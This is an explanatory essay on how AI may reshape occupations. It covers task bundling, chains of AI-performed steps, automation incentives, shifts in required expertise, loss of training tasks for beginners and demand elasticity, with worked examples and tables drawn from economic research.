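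Garicano's other example is accounting. Bookkeeping clerks record transactions and reconcile ledgers, which he considers a weak bundle. The official projections he cites show their numbers falling by 6 per cent over the decade to 2034. Accountants interpret tax law for particular clients and sign audits that banks rely on. The same projections show their numbers growing by 5 per cent, although in 2013 Frey and Osborne put their probability of automation at 94 per cent. But accountants also have more training than clerks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of bundling.

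An assessor has to judge the strength of a bundle of tasks before knowing whether the job survives, from what holds the tasks together. Calling a bundle strong because the job survived is circular, and the label then predicts nothing.

Liability is one of the ties between tasks. If AI drafts a report, a person signs it and the report turns out to be wrong, the client will want to know who is responsible. When several contributors produce one result, it can be very hard to work out whose part failed. Making one person answer for everything avoids that dispute, but that person will want to be involved enough in the work to be comfortable signing it. If a quick check is enough for that, liability alone is a weak tie.

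A second tie is shared context, which is what a person must know about earlier work to continue it. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, treats the loss of this context as the main drawback of dividing a job, because everyone who receives part of the work must reconstruct what came before. The problem is especially serious when nobody can predict which tasks a case will need. A call about a small billing error may turn out to involve a customer who is about to leave. At a customer service company in Hangzhou that had used its own specialised AI model for two years, a senior manager told Garicano's co-author Yanhui Wu that separating routine from delicate tasks would require "frequent switches between the AI and human modes". The company still relied on people to recognise what customers were not saying outright.

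Tasks also belong together when doing one teaches the worker something useful for another. Garicano gives the example of a radiologist who reads a scan better after speaking with the patient. A teacher who marks essays learns which points the class misunderstood and explains them again the next day. If AI does the marking, the teacher saves time, but lessons may get worse unless the AI also reports which points the class misunderstood.

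None of these ties is permanent. A new employee might need a week to read a client's correspondence, whereas an AI system with access to the files can search them in minutes. As context becomes easier to hand over, companies can divide jobs that they couldn't divide before. *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (Markus' Academy, 2026) summarises a talk in which Garicano called unbundling, rather than automation, the real threat to workers. If coordination becomes easier, AI takes over more of the tasks and leaves people with little of the original job. More people can do the remaining work, so it pays less.

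Easier coordination could also lead employers to combine tasks. Gans shows that AI can change the boundaries between jobs by preserving context, without automating any task. When AI does automate a task, the effect on jobs depends partly on how people use it. If work goes into and comes out of the AI system in a fixed form, the employer can split the job around it. If operating the system requires knowledge of the case, the person who has that knowledge may take on more tasks.

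There is still little direct evidence on which of these is happening. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compared job postings on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. Postings that asked for AI skills, AI tools or improvements to AI output contained slightly more tasks than other postings. They also combined tasks that clients had rarely requested together before generative AI, even when the number of tasks was similar. Their fixed budgets were about 52 per cent larger than those of other postings in the same line of work and month.

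This suggests that some buyers want broader projects from one person. But clients who ask for AI skills may have more ambitious projects to begin with, and findings about freelance postings may not apply to permanent jobs. The study, by researchers at OpenAI and Upwork, provides even less evidence about work that clients stopped posting because they could do it themselves with AI.

### Runs of adjacent steps

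The order of the tasks matters as well. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) describe a data scientist who defines a business question, finds the data, analyses them, drafts a report and presents it. The data scientist could ask AI only to draft the report, or could have it find the data, analyse them and draft the report, with a person checking only the end result. Demirer and colleagues call such a run of steps a chain.

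Having an AI do several steps in a row saves checking time, because a person checks only the final report. Suppose the AI completes each step correctly nine times out of ten, a person needs 60 minutes to check a report, and the AI starts again whenever the report fails the check. The expected checking time is 60/0.9, or 67 minutes, if the AI only writes the report. It rises to 60/0.9², or 74 minutes, if the AI also does the analysis, and to 60/0.9³, or 82 minutes, if it finds the data too.

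Now suppose the data scientist could find the data by hand in 20 minutes, while checking data that the AI had found would take 30 minutes per attempt, or 33 on average counting repeat attempts. If this step stood alone, it should stay with the person. But including it in the AI's chain of steps adds only about 8 minutes of checking, so it should go to the AI. A person can therefore lose a task that they do better than AI because it lies next to tasks that AI does well.

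Checking the final report probably takes longer when AI has done all the earlier steps, but the calculation assumes that it doesn't. If the AI used last year's sales figures, the report may look sensible, and the reviewer will find the mistake only by going back to the data. The harder it is to detect early errors in the finished product, the more often a person has to stop the chain of AI steps to check the work.

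When chains become practical, the change can be sudden. A small improvement in reliability may have no effect on how a company organises the work until it makes a longer chain worthwhile, and several steps then move to AI together. This is less likely when the tasks AI can do are scattered, because each separate group needs its own check. If AI can do six out of ten tasks in two occupations, but the six are consecutive in one and human tasks split them into three pairs in the other, the first occupation needs one check and the second needs three.

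Demirer and colleagues tested these ideas by combining the 2023 exposure labels with records of how people used Claude. They asked a language model for the order in which workers do their tasks, because O*NET doesn't give it. They also used 525 groups of business activities, such as those in procurement and order management, whose sequence practitioners had documented.

They found that the steps people did with AI tended to be next to each other. The average run was 1.45 steps in the O*NET data and 1.16 in the documented processes. Both are very short, though longer than they would be if the steps were in random order. The usage data come from research published in 2025, and AI agents have since become much better at long pieces of work.

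In the O*NET data, AI was also more likely to do a task if it did the one immediately before or after. In comparisons between similar tasks or similar occupations, each adjacent task done by AI raised the probability by about 4 to 6 percentage points. Tasks two places away made no detectable difference.

The two sets of data gave different results for the last finding, on scattered tasks. Documented processes whose exposed steps were more dispersed had fewer of their steps done with AI, even when the share of exposed steps was the same. In the O*NET data, the effect was close to zero. Demirer and colleagues think this is because the language model's guesses about the order of tasks are less accurate than the documented sequences. That is plausible, but the documented processes had a weakness too, because matching them to O*NET tasks left only 4 per cent of their steps with a record of AI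 use.

All three results are correlations, and a step counts as done with AI in the records whether or not a person checked it. The results support the claim that neighbouring tasks matter, but they don't show that companies already run long chains of AI steps without supervision. An assessor can use the idea without these data by listing the steps of a typical piece of work in order and marking where a person has to intervene.

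### Jobs with few tasks

Even when AI can do a job's tasks, whether anyone will pay to automate them depends partly on how many tasks the job has. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* (March 2026), Imas and Shukla argued that companies have the strongest reason to automate jobs with few tasks, because automating the last task removes the job's entire wage bill.

They imagine a company with 100 people in the same job, each costing $80,000 a year, where automating one task costs $10 million. If that is the only task that still needs a person, automating it saves the full $8 million a year and pays for itself in 15 months. If the task takes up a twentieth of the job and the other nineteen still need people, automating it saves at most $400,000 a year, and the company would need at least 25 years to recover the cost.

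Imas and Shukla therefore worry more about long-haul truck drivers than about management consultants, even though consultants have much higher exposure scores. A consultant does research, analyses data, prepares presentations, advises clients and coordinates a team. AI can draft the slides, which leaves the consultant more time for clients. A truck driver mainly drives, and at the time of their essay companies such as Aurora Innovation and Kodiak Robotics already had driverless trucks on certain routes. If the technology becomes reliable on most long-haul routes, the driver may have little left to do.

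Sources disagree about how much truck drivers do besides driving. Imas and Shukla say that others do the loading and the logistics. Gittleman and Monaco (2020), in *Truck-Driving Jobs*, had earlier concluded that forecasts of millions of lost jobs were overstated, partly because drivers do more than drive and employers will still need those other tasks done. They also noted that people often overcount truck drivers by misreading the official classification, so Imas and Shukla's figure of roughly 3 million may be too high. Gittleman and Monaco's assessment of the technology is old, but their point about other tasks still holds.

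A long-haul driver's tasks besides driving may not save the job. Their number matters less than whether they have to happen on the road. A haulage company could use driverless trucks between depots and have local drivers make the deliveries and deal with customers. Somebody would still inspect the trucks, but one inspector at a depot can see dozens in a day.

The investment argument is weaker for desk work because it assumes that automating each task requires its own expensive project, as automating truck driving does. Once a company has connected a general-purpose AI agent to its files and software, trying the agent on another task may cost very little. A job made up of twenty tasks therefore has less protection if the same agent can attempt them all.

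Task counts can also mislead, because O*NET may list twenty tasks for an occupation in which two fill most of the week. Weighting the tasks by time helps, but *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work* (Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) bases its weights on how often workers report doing each task. Those weights are shares of time only if every task in the occupation takes equally long. A ten-minute inspection and a ten-hour drive would get the same weight if a driver did each once a day, so it is better to ask workers how many hours they spend on each task.

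An assessor who knows the hours spent on each task can square each task's share of the total time, add the squares and divide 1 by the sum. Four tasks that take equal time give a result of 4. If one task takes 85 per cent of the time and three others take 5 per cent each, the result is about 1.4, which describes the job more accurately than "four tasks".

### How long a strong bundle protects

A reader of Imas and Shukla's essay drew a less comforting conclusion for office workers. If companies invest only when one task is left, a job with many interdependent tasks will seem safe for a long time, and its workers will become more and more valuable, until the job abruptly disappears.

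In the four-task example, once the machine does three tasks, the worker does the fourth at a quality of 4. If the machine's quality is 0.8, giving it the last task cuts output by 80 per cent. At a machine quality of 3 the loss is only 25 per cent, and at 4 there is no loss. Total output rises as the machine improves, so wages could rise too until the employer no longer needs the worker. That would happen before the machine's quality reaches 4, because dismissing the worker also saves the wage.

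Gans accepts that wages become harder to predict once full automation is a realistic prospect, because the worker's contribution may be growing while the employer's alternative to that worker improves. High pay and plenty of work are therefore poor evidence that an occupation is safe. The obstacle that still prevents AI from doing the last task is more informative, since a legal requirement may last for decades but a shortage of good data may last a year.

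The end may be more gradual. Companies differ in their customers, software and tolerance for mistakes, so they are unlikely to all reach the last task at the same time. New tasks can also appear before the old ones are gone.

### Average and concentrated exposure

The best evidence that the spread of exposure within a job matters comes from before generative AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) studied American companies from 2010 to 2023. It used the résumés of employees who had built AI systems to identify each company's uses of AI, then compared these uses with O*NET task descriptions.

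An occupation's average exposure to AI doesn't show how concentrated that exposure is in a few tasks. Two jobs might each have five equally long tasks and an average exposure of 0.2. In one, AI can do a single task completely, such as filing expense reports, and the worker can spend the freed time on the other four. In the other, a basic chatbot does a fifth of every task. That worker has no untouched task to move to, so the employer is more likely to reduce the number of workers.

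The data fitted this account. A one-standard-deviation increase in average exposure reduced an occupation's share of its company's employment by about 14.5 per cent over five years. A one-standard-deviation increase in concentration raised it by about 7.5 per cent. Companies that adopted AI also grew faster, which offset much of the remaining loss for exposed occupations. Even so, business, financial and engineering occupations lost nearly 2 per cent of their share of employment over five years.

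A growing company might hire AI specialists and other staff at the same time. To account for this, Hampole and colleagues used differences in where companies had traditionally recruited. If a company had long hired from a university that later produced many AI graduates, it could adopt AI more cheaply for reasons unrelated to its current prospects. This makes the results more convincing than a simple correlation between exposure and employment.

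These findings are a less certain guide to the present. The résumé data cover AI that companies built themselves but not AI they bought. The AI of that period usually did one narrow thing, such as predicting demand or detecting fraud, whereas an agent can help with most computer work. If exposure is now spread more evenly across office jobs, fewer workers will be able to move to tasks that AI doesn't affect, and the protective effect will be smaller.

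These results should not reassure truck drivers, whose exposure is concentrated in driving. That task fills most of their day, so their average exposure is high as well. Concentration helps when a worker has enough other useful work to do.

It also matters whose job includes the other work. In Gans's model of job boundaries, protecting a senior job can eliminate a junior one. Suppose an accountant advises clients while an assistant reconciles their accounts. AI becomes able to do the reconciling, but using it properly requires knowledge of the client, which the accountant has. The accountant keeps the advising and takes over the reconciling with AI, so the senior job grows and the assistant's job disappears.

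This is a theoretical result, and an employer could instead train the assistant to supervise the AI. But it shows why assessing one occupation at a time can miss the damage. Even if lawyers or accountants have a strong bundle, the people who prepare their work could still be vulnerable.

### Questions for someone in the job

Occupational databases omit most of what an assessor needs to know about a bundle of tasks, but people who do the work can usually describe it. They also have an interest in believing that nobody could divide their job, so it helps to ask them about particular days and cases rather than their opinion of AI, and to ask a manager or client the same questions. Existing divisions of the work are especially good evidence. If a colleague covers a task during holidays without trouble, or a competitor already outsources it, the task is probably easy to separate.

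1. What were the steps in the last piece of work you finished, in order, and how long did each take? Mark the ones AI could do. If they form a long run, and the finished product would reveal any mistakes, AI may take the whole run.
2. If someone else had done the step before yours, what would you have had to ask them? "Nothing, it's all on the form" points to a weak bundle. An hour of questions points to a strong one, unless the answers are all in files that AI can read.
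3. Can you tell at the start which cases will be difficult, and how much of your week do they take? *The Last Human Gate* (2026) warns that success on routine cases doesn't reveal how much labour the exceptions need. If AI handles 80 per cent of cases but the rest take 60 per cent of the hours, it saves at most 40 per cent of the work.
4. When did doing one part of your job last help you with another? A specific recent example is worth more than a general claim that everything is connected.
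5. Who answers for a mistake, and what would that person need to see before signing work that AI had done? If a brief check would be enough, one person may be able to sign for what ten people used to produce.
6. If you had one more free day each week, what would you do with it, and would your clients notice? An answer that clients would pay for suggests that the focus effect is real. If the answer is "more of the same", the number of jobs depends on whether there is more of the same to do.
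7. Which activities take up most of your week, and what would your employer do with the rest if a machine took those over? The employer might keep you for the remaining work, give it to a colleague or stop doing it.
8. Who prepares work for you, and would you still need them if you had the AI yourself? The job at risk may be theirs.

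## Finding out whether AI takes the expert tasks or the simple ones

When AI takes over part of a job that is expensive to divide among several workers, each worker spends all their time on the remaining tasks. If those tasks are difficult, fewer people can do the job and employers have to pay more. Pay tends to fall if the remaining tasks are easy, because many more people can do the job.

Autor and Thompson built a theory around this difference to explain why two occupations can lose a similar share of their tasks to machines and end up in opposite positions.

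### Why pay and employment can move in opposite directions

Expertise is the ability to do a task that most workers cannot do without training. It earns higher pay because it is scarce, and people who lack it cannot enter the jobs that require it. Almost any adult can greet customers or box light goods, so employers pay nothing extra for those abilities.

Autor and Thompson assume that someone who can do a difficult task can also do all the easier ones, but not the other way round. They also assume that every worker in an occupation must be able to do all the tasks that machines have not taken over. Most professionals file their own travel receipts, for example, because only the traveller knows what each expense was for.

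If a machine takes over one of an occupation's simple tasks, the workers spend more of their time on work that few people can do, so their pay rises. People who could do only the simple part no longer qualify for the job, so the pool of workers shrinks.

If the machine takes over the hardest task instead, people who lacked that skill can enter the occupation. They may earn more than before, but the people already there lose the extra pay their training brought. Either way, pay and employment move in opposite directions, whereas both usually fall when customers want less of some kind of work.

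### Accounting clerks and inventory clerks

Computers took over many routine tasks from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. For accounting clerks, these included recording transactions and reconciling bank statements, which left them mostly solving problems and making decisions that required specialised knowledge. For inventory clerks, they included computing prices and checking stock against specifications, which left mostly counting, stocking and weighing.

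| United States | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −31% |
| Their hourly pay, allowing for inflation | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Inventory clerks | 0.538 million | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Their hourly pay, allowing for inflation | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

Inventory clerks earned more than accounting clerks in 1980. Average pay across all occupations rose by about a quarter over the period, so relative to other workers, accounting clerks gained only about 10 per cent and inventory clerks lost about 30 per cent.

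Autor and Thompson acknowledge another possible reason for the fall in the number of accounting clerks. Companies need a limited amount of bookkeeping, so once each clerk could do far more of it, employers may have wanted fewer clerks, however many qualified people were available. They exclude this possibility from the theory by assuming that when the price falls, customers buy so much more that their total spending rises.

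Saturated demand is a rival explanation that deserves more attention than the footnote it gets. In the mathematical version of the theory, an occupation that loses its simple tasks keeps the same number of workers and shrinks only relative to occupations that have become easier to enter. But the number of accounting clerks fell by almost a third, which saturated demand would explain more directly. It could also fit the rise in average pay if the lowest-paid clerks were the ones who left. Autor and Thompson tried to separate changes in who does a job from changes in what similar workers earn, but their data were not precise enough.

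The difference between the two explanations matters to someone choosing a career, because they would have a reason to train as a clerk if qualified clerks were scarce, but not if there were too little work for clerks.

### Measuring expertise by rare words

To test the theory on more than two occupations, Autor and Thompson had to measure the expertise in thousands of tasks, which they did using the words in the task descriptions. Specialists say "elasticity" because it replaces a sentence of explanation, so a description with rare words from one subject probably refers to specialised work. The words need to be specific to a subject as well as rare. "Pernicious" is rare, but it appears in law, medicine and journalism, so it is little help in identifying the subject.

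The scores came from a guide to the vocabulary of American educational texts, which rates each word by how often it occurs and how widely it is spread across subjects. The scale is logarithmic, so "luminance", at 30.5, is about a thousand times rarer than "color", at 61. Autor and Thompson reversed the scale so that rare words scored high, averaged the word scores in each task, and then averaged the task scores in each occupation.

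The method misjudges some words and tasks. "Mop" looks like an expert word because it seldom appears in textbooks, so Autor and Thompson corrected for such cases with a list of 3,000 words that ten-year-olds know. A physicist's task of devising "procedures for physical testing of materials" looks simple because the words are common. Among managers, higher scores went with slightly lower pay, perhaps because their task descriptions are vague. Across all occupations, though, a score one standard deviation higher went with about 36 per cent higher pay in 2018, and much of this link remained after allowing for education.

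They then compared task descriptions from 1977 with those from 2018. The wording had changed almost everywhere, so they matched the descriptions by meaning, much as Anthropic matches conversations to tasks. A task from 1977 counted as removed if no task from 2018 was close enough in meaning.

File clerks, for instance, still sorted and stored documents in 2018, but they no longer punched data onto cards. Losing such tasks raised the occupation's average expertise by 0.23 standard deviations. But file clerks had also begun typing data into computers, which scored as very simple work and lowered the average by 0.28. An occupation can therefore lose simple tasks without becoming more expert if the new tasks are simple too.

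### Results for 303 occupations

The main results cover changes between 1980 and 2018. Each row of the table compares occupations of the same broad type and shows the effect of one change with the other held constant.

| Change in an occupation | Pay | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Average expertise rises by 0.1 standard deviations | About 1.8% higher | About 5% lower |
| Number of tasks grows by 10% | About 3.3% higher | About 14% higher |

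If AI takes many simple tasks, the remaining work is harder, which raises pay, but the loss of tasks lowers it. An assessor therefore needs to know both how much work remains and how difficult it is.

These are averages, and individual occupations vary widely around them. Changes in expertise account for only about 4 per cent of the differences in pay growth between occupations of the same broad type. The theory is more useful for predicting the direction of a change than its size.

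The results could also be misleading if rising pay had led employers to automate simple tasks, rather than automation raising pay. Autor and Thompson therefore calculated how each occupation's expertise would change if all the tasks that were routine in 1977 disappeared. Relative pay later fell in occupations predicted to lose expertise and rose in those predicted to gain it. This is better evidence than the simple comparison because the prediction uses only information from the beginning of the period.

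The equivalent result for employment is less secure. It appears only if the analysis leaves out four occupations that almost collapsed, including telephone operators and textile machine operators. The reason to exclude them is that the theory is about jobs in which people still have something to do. But someone assessing an occupation today doesn't know whether it will almost collapse too.

### Taxi drivers and satellite navigation

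In MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*, Thompson attributes the growing number of taxi drivers and their lower pay to satellite navigation, which took over the expert task. But ride-hailing companies such as Uber also changed the business in those years, so we can't tell from the American figures alone how much navigation contributed.

Experiments in Singapore provide more direct evidence that navigation apps open ride-hail driving to more people. Strategic Management Society's *Deskilling tech levels the job market for ride hail drivers* describes how Pinchuan Ong and I.P.L. Png asked drivers in 2024 to choose between imaginary jobs with and without a map app. Drivers who knew the city less well were less likely to accept a job without the app and would give up more of their earnings to have it. One said, "Without the map app, I simply could not do the job."

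Ong and Png also had 50 drivers wear heart-rate monitors while finding a destination, some with the app and some without. The drivers with the app were less stressed. So navigation apps attract people to driving both by making the work possible and by making it more pleasant. All the participants were already working drivers, and the experiments did not measure what happens to experienced drivers' pay when new drivers enter the occupation.

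Technology can also reduce the value of experience among people already in the job. *AI, Skill, and Productivity* examined an AI system that suggests routes where taxi drivers are likely to find customers. The system helped only the less skilled drivers, and narrowed their productivity gap with the more skilled drivers by 14 per cent.

### Why colleagues in the same job fare differently

Autor and Thompson's ladder has only one dimension, but people are often good at different things. Freund and Mann therefore give each worker a separate skill level for each kind of task, and make pay depend on how well those skills match the share of the job's time spent on each kind.

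Suppose two lawyers each spend 20 per cent of their time reviewing documents and 80 per cent on other work. Both have a skill of 1 in the other work, but one has a skill of 2 in document review and the other a skill of 0. Their average skills, weighted by time, are 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 and 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. If AI takes over document review, both lawyers spend all their time on the other work, and both averages become 1. These averages represent pay on a logarithmic scale, so pay falls by about 18 per cent for the lawyer who was better at document review and rises by about 22 per cent for the other. This calculation leaves out any change in the price of legal work or in the lawyers' overall productivity.

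Freund and Mann estimated American workers' skills from their pay and choice of jobs, then calculated what would happen if language models automated the tasks that the 2023 labels rate as fully automatable. In their newest results, from June 2026, moderate exposure brings a gain on average, but high exposure brings a loss. People who stay in highly exposed occupations have both the largest gains and the largest losses. Those who gain had entered these occupations because of skills that AI doesn't replace.

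Many of the workers AI hurts stay in their occupations because they have no better option. The other jobs that would suit a good analyst also involve a lot of analysis, so AI lowers what the analyst could earn there too. Some people move into exposed occupations because AI now does the part they were bad at. Overall, social skills become more valuable and analytical skills less so, and low earners do slightly better than high earners.

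These projections assume that people's skills never change. A document specialist who learns to deal with clients would lose less than projected. But the results are a good reason to ask what a particular worker is best at, not only what is typical of the occupation.

### Applying the test to AI

An assessor can do a simple version of the test by listing a job's tasks, estimating how long a new recruit would need to learn each one, and crossing out those that AI takes to see which remain. Training time is only a rough measure of expertise, so it helps to check each estimate against licensing requirements and the pay of people who do only that task.

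An imaginary insurance claims handler divides the week equally between four tasks that need different amounts of training: entering claim details (one week), answering customers' questions (one month), checking claims against the policy (one year) and negotiating disputed claims (three years).

| What AI takes | Average training for what is left | Longest training for any remaining task | Likely effect |
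|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 months | 36 months | None |
| Entering details and answering questions | 24 months | 36 months | Higher pay, fewer people qualified |
| Checking and negotiating | Less than 1 month | 1 month | Lower pay, more people qualified |
| Checking only | 12 months | 36 months | Little change in the expertise required |

The table gives both the average and the longest training because Autor and Thompson's theory is about the most difficult remaining task, whereas their data measure the average. When AI takes the two simplest tasks, the average doubles, but anyone who could do the whole job before can still do it. The people who no longer qualify are those the insurer had hired mainly for the simple work. If it had hired no such people, the claims handlers may become more productive without becoming scarcer.

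A task should be crossed out only if someone without the training can rely on the result. A taxi driver can follow a navigation app without knowing the city, and a mistake usually delays the trip by a few minutes. But a claims handler who has never learned to read a policy can't tell whether AI has wrongly rejected a claim. If the insurer needs somebody to catch such errors, it still needs people with that expertise, though perhaps fewer of them.

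The test also assumes that each worker must do all the remaining tasks. If easier handovers lead an employer to divide the job, the assessor should repeat the test for each new job. But Demirer and colleagues explain that AI can also favour broad jobs. An employer who combines simple and difficult tasks in one job pays an expert's wage for the simple ones too, and this extra cost falls if AI reduces the skill that the job requires.

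### When AI takes the hardest tasks

In Autor and Thompson's model, machines start with the easier expert tasks and move on to harder ones, although they note that the order could be different. AI does not follow that order closely. For example, it may be able to check an insurance policy before it can calm an angry customer, even though checking policies takes people much longer to learn.

In the model, if AI takes all of an occupation's expert tasks, pay drops to that of other jobs anyone can do. Employment jumps as new people come in, then slowly declines as automation continues and other occupations become more attractive. Growth in the workforce may therefore be temporary, though it still benefits the people who can now enter. In the MIT Sloan article, Thompson expects new professions to open up to people as automation removes the hardest parts.

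When AI takes the expert tasks in a job and leaves little else to do, pay and employment can fall together. After the release of ChatGPT, freelance translators completed fewer tasks and earned less, according to research reviewed by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues. A client with a usable machine translation may not need to hire anyone, whereas taxis still needed drivers after navigation apps arrived.

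### Losing the tasks that beginners learn on

AI that takes over simple tasks can raise experienced workers' pay but leave nobody in training to replace them. In *AI could mark the end of young people learning on the job*, Soundararajan describes how beginners traditionally did routine work in return for mentoring and a path to expertise. A trainee who checks hundreds of ordinary insurance claims learns to notice an unusual one. If an experienced colleague can get AI to check the claims, the employer has less reason to hire the trainee. Matt Beane, who wrote *The Skill Code*, warned at a meeting of BHEF, an American forum of businesses and universities, that organisations are putting short-term productivity ahead of novices' skills.

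Autor and Thompson's theory doesn't cover this problem, because it takes the supply of expertise as given. *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations* (Friebel, Huang and colleagues, 2026) models how companies produce that supply. For example, a company with 100 senior workers might lose 12 of them each year. If a tenth of its juniors acquire the necessary skills in a year and a fifth of juniors leave, then 100 juniors produce 8 new seniors, so the company needs 150 juniors to replace the 12 seniors it loses.

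If AI only makes people more productive, it changes none of these rates. A company may shrink, but in the long run it still needs three juniors for every two seniors. If AI helps juniors learn twice as fast, 75 juniors are enough, and the proportion of juniors falls permanently.

The short run is much worse for beginners. The number of tasks is fixed in the model, so when productivity jumps, existing seniors can do more of the work and companies stop hiring juniors. Friebel and colleagues call the people who start their careers at this time a "lost cohort". Later there are too few seniors, so companies hire many juniors again, and the next group has unusually good opportunities. The slower hiring of young people in some exposed occupations could be the start of such a cycle, but it could also be permanent.

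The recovery depends on juniors continuing to learn. In the model, every task teaches them equally well. If AI takes the tasks that taught the most and juniors learn at half the speed, 300 of them are needed by the same calculation, just when they have less useful work to do. A company that can hire experienced people from elsewhere has little reason to pay for this training, since the people it trains may leave for a competitor.

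It is unclear whether AI speeds up learning or slows it down. Friebel and colleagues cite evidence that AI helps less experienced workers catch up faster, but also a study in which students with unrestricted access to AI performed better at first and then did worse in exams taken without it. Workers can produce good answers with AI without learning to produce them on their own, and employers may not notice until a worker faces a case that AI gets wrong.

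The World Economic Forum (2026) recommends giving beginners low-stakes tasks while they train for more complex work, and having them help check AI's output. The first suggestion is sensible if employers are willing to pay for work that AI could do more cheaply. The second is difficult because beginners often lack the knowledge to recognise its mistakes.

Only some simple tasks are worth preserving for training. To identify them, an assessor can ask experienced workers what they learned from each task they did in their first year. A claims handler may have learned nothing from typing in addresses. But if checking routine claims taught them to recognize suspicious ones, an insurer that hands the checking to AI will have to find another way to teach that skill.

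## Estimating whether cheaper work will be bought in greater quantity

If AI lets an insurer's claims handlers settle claims one and a half times as fast, the insurer needs about a third fewer handlers, because cheaper settlement won't cause customers to have more accidents. If AI speeds up web developers by the same amount, websites may become cheap enough for many small businesses to order their first one, and the number of developers could grow.

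The two cases differ in demand elasticity, which is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent.

### From productivity to employment

Let *A* be output per worker with AI divided by output per worker without it, and let *e* be the demand elasticity. Assume for now that labour is the only cost, that wages stay the same and that sellers pass on all their savings. The effect on employment then follows in three steps:

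1. Each unit of work takes 1/*A* as much labour as before, so its price falls to 1/*A* of the old price.
2. At the new price, buyers want *A*^*e* times as much, provided the elasticity is the same at every price.
3. Each worker produces *A* times as much, so employment changes by a factor of *A*^*e* ÷ *A*, or *A*^(*e*−1).

If *A* is 1.5, the price falls by a third. With an elasticity of 0.4, buyers purchase 18 per cent more and employment falls by about 22 per cent. With an elasticity of 1.6, they purchase 91 per cent more and employment rises by about 28 per cent. Employment stays the same when the elasticity is 1. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, derives this dividing line from a model of the textile industry.

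The dividing line is at 1 because, when labour is the only cost, all spending goes to wages. The number of jobs can then grow only if total spending grows, which requires the quantity bought to rise by a larger proportion than the price falls.

People who hope AI will create jobs in the occupations it speeds up often rely on Jevons's paradox. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that using a resource more efficiently can increase the total amount people use. More efficient steam engines, for instance, made coal worth burning for many new purposes. The paradox holds only when the elasticity is above 1. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* adds that it applies to workers only if technology cannot easily replace them. If an AI agent can build the extra websites unaided, sales could double without anyone hiring another developer.

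### Costs, profits and quality

The three assumptions are rarely all true. The table shows how employment changes when some of them fail, assuming the work originally sells for $100 a unit and *A* is 1.5.

| Situation | New price | Employment if *e* = 0.4 | Employment if *e* = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is the only cost, and sellers pass on all savings | $67 | −22% | +28% |
| The same, but AI costs $10 per unit | $77 | −26% | +2% |
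| Sellers keep half of the savings | $83 | −28% | −11% |
| Sellers keep all of the savings | $100 | −33% | −33% |
| Sellers pass on all savings, and better quality raises demand by a fifth at any price | $67 | −6% | +53% |

Spending $10 on AI to save $33 of labour removes almost all the job growth in the elastic case. Rent and materials have a similar effect. If they make up half of the price and wages the other half, saving a third of the labour lowers the price by only a sixth, to $83. Employment then falls by 11 per cent even with an elasticity of 1.6, just as it does when sellers keep half of the savings.

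With that elasticity, sellers would have to pass on about two-thirds of the savings to keep employment from falling. A lack of competition does not always prevent this. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) uses a model in which every producer has some control over its price and charges a fixed multiple of its cost, so prices fall by the same percentage as costs. But a company whose customers can't easily leave may keep its old price.

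Better quality can save jobs even when demand barely responds to price. Quality here includes customisation and speed, such as a translation that arrives within the hour. At an elasticity of 0.4, better quality would have to raise demand by about 28 per cent at any given price to keep employment unchanged. Workers who improve quality by spending the freed time on each piece (the focus effect) produce fewer extra pieces, so *A* is lower.

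### Demand that comes late or runs out

An employer can cut staff within months, but new demand often comes only after somebody develops a product and finds customers. Esposito and Zhang simulate this delay for a whole economy. A sudden gain in AI efficiency reduces paid hours by 4.6 per cent at once, whereas the same gain spread over seven years reduces them by only about a quarter of a per cent, and the loss disappears after about seven years.

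The new jobs may also be in companies that don't exist yet. Between 1982 and 1998, as computers spread, new American companies added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing companies lost almost a million a year on balance. Asking current employers about their hiring plans would have missed all of that growth. (Most of those companies had nothing to do with computers, so the figures show how important new companies are, not what computers caused.)

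Over time, demand can become less responsive to falling prices. In a market of 100 possible customers, suppose each would buy one unit, and the most they would pay is spread evenly between $0 and $100. At a price of $80, 20 people buy and spend $1,600 in total. At $50, 50 people buy and spend $2,500. At $20, 80 people buy and spend $1,600 again. If labour is the only cost, employment rises by more than half and then falls back to its starting level. The elasticity is 4 at a price of $80 but only 0.25 at $20, even though the customers' preferences stay the same.

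Bessen uses this idea to explain why employment in several manufacturing industries rose for decades and then fell, while productivity kept growing. When cloth was expensive, people bought it only for essential clothing, and each fall in price made new uses affordable. Eventually most people had all the clothes and curtains they wanted.

| American industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
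| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Bessen calls these estimates very rough, but the fall is too large to be measurement error. In the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton textiles rose almost thirtyfold, while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, partly because the population and its income grew too. The industry therefore needed more than three times as much labour. Cotton and synthetic weaving employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958, but 16,000 in 2011. Imports account for some of that loss, especially after the mid-1990s.

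This history suggests that today's elasticity may not predict the effect of very large productivity gains. An elasticity of 1.6 might hold if AI makes legal advice a third cheaper, but it is unlikely to hold if the price falls by 95 per cent. Bessen limited the analysis to the next ten or twenty years for this reason, and because AI might eventually replace people completely in many occupations. Demand for the work would then no longer create jobs for them.

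### What makes demand elastic

Unmet need is the main reason for high elasticity. Richmond looks for new buyers, more frequent use and more customisation. An assessor can often see unmet need directly when customers ask for a quote and then don't buy, or when people do the work badly themselves because they can't afford a professional. Waiting lists are more ambiguous, because they show that people want more of the work, but a lower price won't bring in new buyers if people already pay little or nothing. Faster work could still shorten the list without eliminating any jobs.

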